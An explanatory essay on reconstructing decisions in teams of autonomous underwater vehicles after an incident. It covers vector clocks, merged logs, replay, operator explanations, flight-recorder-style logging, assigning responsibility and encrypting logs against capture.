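A vector clock with five 12-bit counters would fill 23% of a packet. A team with fixed time slots can instead send four bits, each showing whether the latest packet from one of the other transmitters arrived. Investigators can then calculate the vector clocks ashore. If every vehicle returns, they don't need the four bits, because each vehicle's log lists what it received. If a vehicle is lost, the bits it sent may be the only record of what it received.

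Lamport's happened-before relation links events on different vehicles only through packets that arrive, but a vehicle can also act because it received nothing. For example, a claim to a contact lapses after ten cycles of silence. A merged log therefore has to include empty time slots as events.

### What the surviving logs settle

| Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did vehicle 3 have the order? | Its slots for the relay were empty four times | **Answered:** no |
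| Could another vehicle have warned it? | Vehicle 1 had the order and received vehicle 3's announcement | **Answered:** yes, but its software had no rule for passing orders on |
| Did vehicle 2 have the order when it sent its report? | It acknowledged the order 50 seconds later | **Narrowed:** a two in three chance |
| Where did vehicle 2 fall silent? | Its last packet arrived at 10:07:40 | **Narrowed:** probably within 150 metres of its last position |
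| Did vehicle 2's own sonar detect contact 14? | Only its report | **Open** |
| Why did vehicle 2 not return? | None | **Open** |

Vehicle 1 had two slots to repeat the order before vehicle 3 reached the divers, so it had a 75% chance of getting the warning through.

The relay broadcast twice before vehicle 2 acknowledged, so vehicle 2 must have received at least one of the broadcasts. The probability of receiving at least one is 75%, and the probability of receiving the first is 50%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the two in three chance that vehicle 2 received the first broadcast. The four bits described above would have shown whether it did.

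The estimate of where vehicle 2 fell silent is based on missing packets. If it had transmitted in its next two slots, there would have been only a 1 in 64 chance that vehicles 1 and 3 and the relay all missed both packets. It therefore probably stopped transmitting within 100 seconds, during which it could travel 150 metres. If a layer of water blocked its signals instead, it may have travelled much further.

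The open question about the sonar matters most to whether the team followed the rule. If vehicle 2 only repeated vehicle 1's detection, then only one vehicle had detected contact 14, and the rule did not permit the inspection even without the supervisor's order. A single bit in the report could have recorded whether vehicle 2 had its own contact, but nobody could check whether that contact was real without the sonar data.

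### Running the decision again

In replay, investigators run the recorded inputs through the same software version and check whether it makes the same decision. *Replay Debugging of Complex Real-Time Systems* (Sundmark, Thane and colleagues, 2003) describes doing this for two working systems, an industrial robot controller with millions of lines of code and, in a smaller study, a military aircraft radar. Li's system reproduced the recorded final state exactly in all 103 simulated episodes, but it did so by rebuilding the robot's model of the world from logged updates, which is easier than rerunning the software that made the decisions. Li also left logs with several writers to future work, and a team's merged log is of this kind because each vehicle writes its own entries.

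Several things can make a replay differ from the original:

- *Random choices.* If the software breaks a tie between two tasks at random, the log needs the random number.
- *Timing.* *Retriever* (2026) points out that ROS, widely used robot software, has no fixed rule for the order in which a program handles messages from several sources. If a battery warning and a teammate's report arrive almost together, their order may change the decision.
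- *Missing sonar data.* A vehicle that kept only its list of contacts lets investigators replay the choice between tasks, but not the detection.
- *Learned components.* A neural network with the same inputs and settings should make the same choice again, but its numbers are not reasons. Investigators can only change the inputs and see when the choice changes.

Counterfactual replay tests whether a packet affected a decision by rerunning the vehicle's software with that packet added or removed. Investigators first confirm that vehicle 3's software repeats the real decision. They then add the relay's order to its inputs at 10:00:46, when the packet should have arrived, and run the software again. If vehicle 3 now stays in its lane, the inspection depended on the loss of that packet. But vehicle 3 also stays in its lane if they instead remove vehicle 2's report, which did arrive. The inspection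 therefore depended on both the lost order and the report, and replay cannot show which mattered more.

The answer is most reliable for the first decision that changes. After that, vehicle 3 is in a different place, where it recorded no sonar data and might have received different packets. Its teammates would also have received different messages, so investigators would have to rerun their software too, including the lost vehicle's.

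In ten minutes, the example team's 20 one-way links lose about 120 packets. Adding each one back on its own takes 120 replays, and adding back every possible pair takes another 7,140. Investigators therefore have to start with the packets that contain orders, approvals or bids.

### Explanations for operators

A supervisor often wants to know why the team made a decision during the mission, while the full logs are still underwater. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues write in *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (2022) that operators typically get little or no information to explain unexpected behaviour. One response to this problem is MIRIAM, a chat assistant that answers questions about underwater vehicles. It was developed from a tool for writing reports after missions, according to *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018).

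Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, had an expert explain vehicles' behaviour aloud while watching recorded missions, and turned the explanations into a decision tree for the assistant MIRIAM. When asked why a vehicle was spiralling up, MIRIAM might answer that the vehicle was getting a satellite fix or moving to a safe depth, with medium confidence in each. Twenty-one specialists, seven for each style of explanation, then rated how much the explanations helped them understand the vehicles, but nobody tested their understanding. Explanations with several short reasons scored 5.9 out of 7, those with several detailed reasons 5.3, and those with one detailed reason 5.0.

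In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of vehicle behaviour on 21 people, who watched simulated missions and answered questions with three possible answers each. They got 76% right with explanations of why a vehicle acted, 70% with explanations of why it did not do something else, and 60% with explanations of what it would do if conditions changed. Guessing would give 33%. Nobody watched the missions without explanations, so some of the correct answers may have come from the video alone. With explanations of why a vehicle acted, people correctly answered every question about the vehicle's decisions, but only 47% of those about where things were.

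A model can correctly predict what a vehicle does and still give the wrong reason for it. In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023) trained a substitute model to predict a vehicle's behaviour from five facts about its state, such as its current objective and whether it had found an obstacle. The model was right about 90% of the time in simulation and 99% of the time in a Boston trial that used two surface boats and left out one of the six behaviours. In one simulated case, it gave a false explanation because one of the five facts still indicated that a vehicle had not started its survey when it already had.

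In that work, one boat looked for obstacles and warned the other. The substitute model's inputs included whether there was an obstacle, but not which boat had found it. A similar model might correctly predict that vehicle 3 would inspect contact 14, but its explanation might include only that a contact was nearby and leave out vehicle 2's report. Such an explanation can help a supervisor follow the mission, but in an inquiry it is a hypothesis to check against the packets and the rule that vehicle 3's software recorded when it decided.

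### Recorders and lost vehicles

Aircraft and cars already carry recorders that help investigators reconstruct what happened. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposes that every robot should have an "ethical black box" that records its sensor inputs, motor commands and high-level decisions. Like existing recorders, it would overwrite the oldest data. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. On a mission of several days, even a 25-hour recorder could overwrite the decision that sent a vehicle off course. A vehicle should therefore overwrite only its sonar data and keep everything else, since a month of the whole team's packets takes up only about 8 megabytes.

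*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard, but for robots that work among people. The new international code for autonomous ships is not written for underwater vehicles either. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the US Coast Guard, and has applied voluntarily since July 2026. The IMO expects a mandatory version to take effect in January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*).

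A recorder helps only if someone recovers it. *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) covers a British vehicle lost under an Antarctic ice shelf. The inquiry board could not examine the vehicle and never identified the actual cause. It judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely, and put the chance that the fault arose during manufacture or assembly at 52%. These estimates are expert judgments based on an analysis of possible failures. In 2024, another vehicle, Ran, missed its meeting point under the Dotson Ice Shelf, and acoustic, helicopter and drone searches found nothing, according to the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration (ITGC).

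Both vehicles were working alone under the ice. A vehicle lost from a team leaves more evidence, because its teammates have stored whatever they received from it.

### Who was responsible

Investigators can use logs to find out who could have changed the outcome, which they need to know before deciding who was responsible. For contact 14, the relay's log shows that the supervisor forbade the inspection within 40 seconds of the report and never received vehicle 3's announcement. Vehicle 3 followed its rules with the information it had. The remaining decisions were made by the people who let vehicles inspect contacts unless forbidden, and who gave vehicle 1 no rule for passing orders on. To judge those people fairly, investigators also need the approval's exact wording, the test results its author had seen, and a record of what was on the supervisor's screen.

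A commander needs a narrower answer before the next dive. The logs of vehicle 3 and the relay are enough to show that a prohibition can arrive too late, so the commander can require approval for inspections near divers without waiting to learn what happened to vehicle 2.

### When an opponent recovers the log

On 8 September 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards released pictures of an American Dive-LD underwater vehicle that they said they had captured in the Strait of Hormuz. The defence publisher Janes reported that the US military blamed a malfunction more than a day earlier. The Guards had announced an attack on an uncrewed American submarine on 6 September, but did not link it to the capture. These statements don't establish why the vehicle failed, and Iran now has any log still on board.

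A US military spokesman told DefenseScoop that the vehicle had collected no sensitive data and carried no classified sonar. Trevithick (2026) notes in *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured* that its design allowed for the risk of losing it in contested waters. Stone and Jeans (2026) report in *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* that analysts expect Iran to try to open up the hardware but say the software has built-in defences.

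A team's log would be valuable to an opponent even without secret sensor data, because it contains the search lanes, the relay's schedule and the rules for silence. For example, an opponent who learns that claims lapse after ten cycles knows how long to jam the link.

A vehicle can encrypt each log entry with a public key, while the private key needed to read it stays ashore. An opponent can then destroy the log but not read it, and investigators who recover the vehicle can still decrypt it. This is a better compromise than having the vehicle erase its log when it detects tampering or drifts out of its area, which would destroy the evidence from exactly the missions that went wrong.

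This does not protect the information the vehicle needs for its next decision, such as its current task list, approvals and rules, which has to stay readable on board. Sharing copies of the reasons for decisions among vehicles creates a similar risk. Investigators can learn more from the surviving logs when a teammate is lost, but an opponent who captures one working vehicle may also learn more about all of them.
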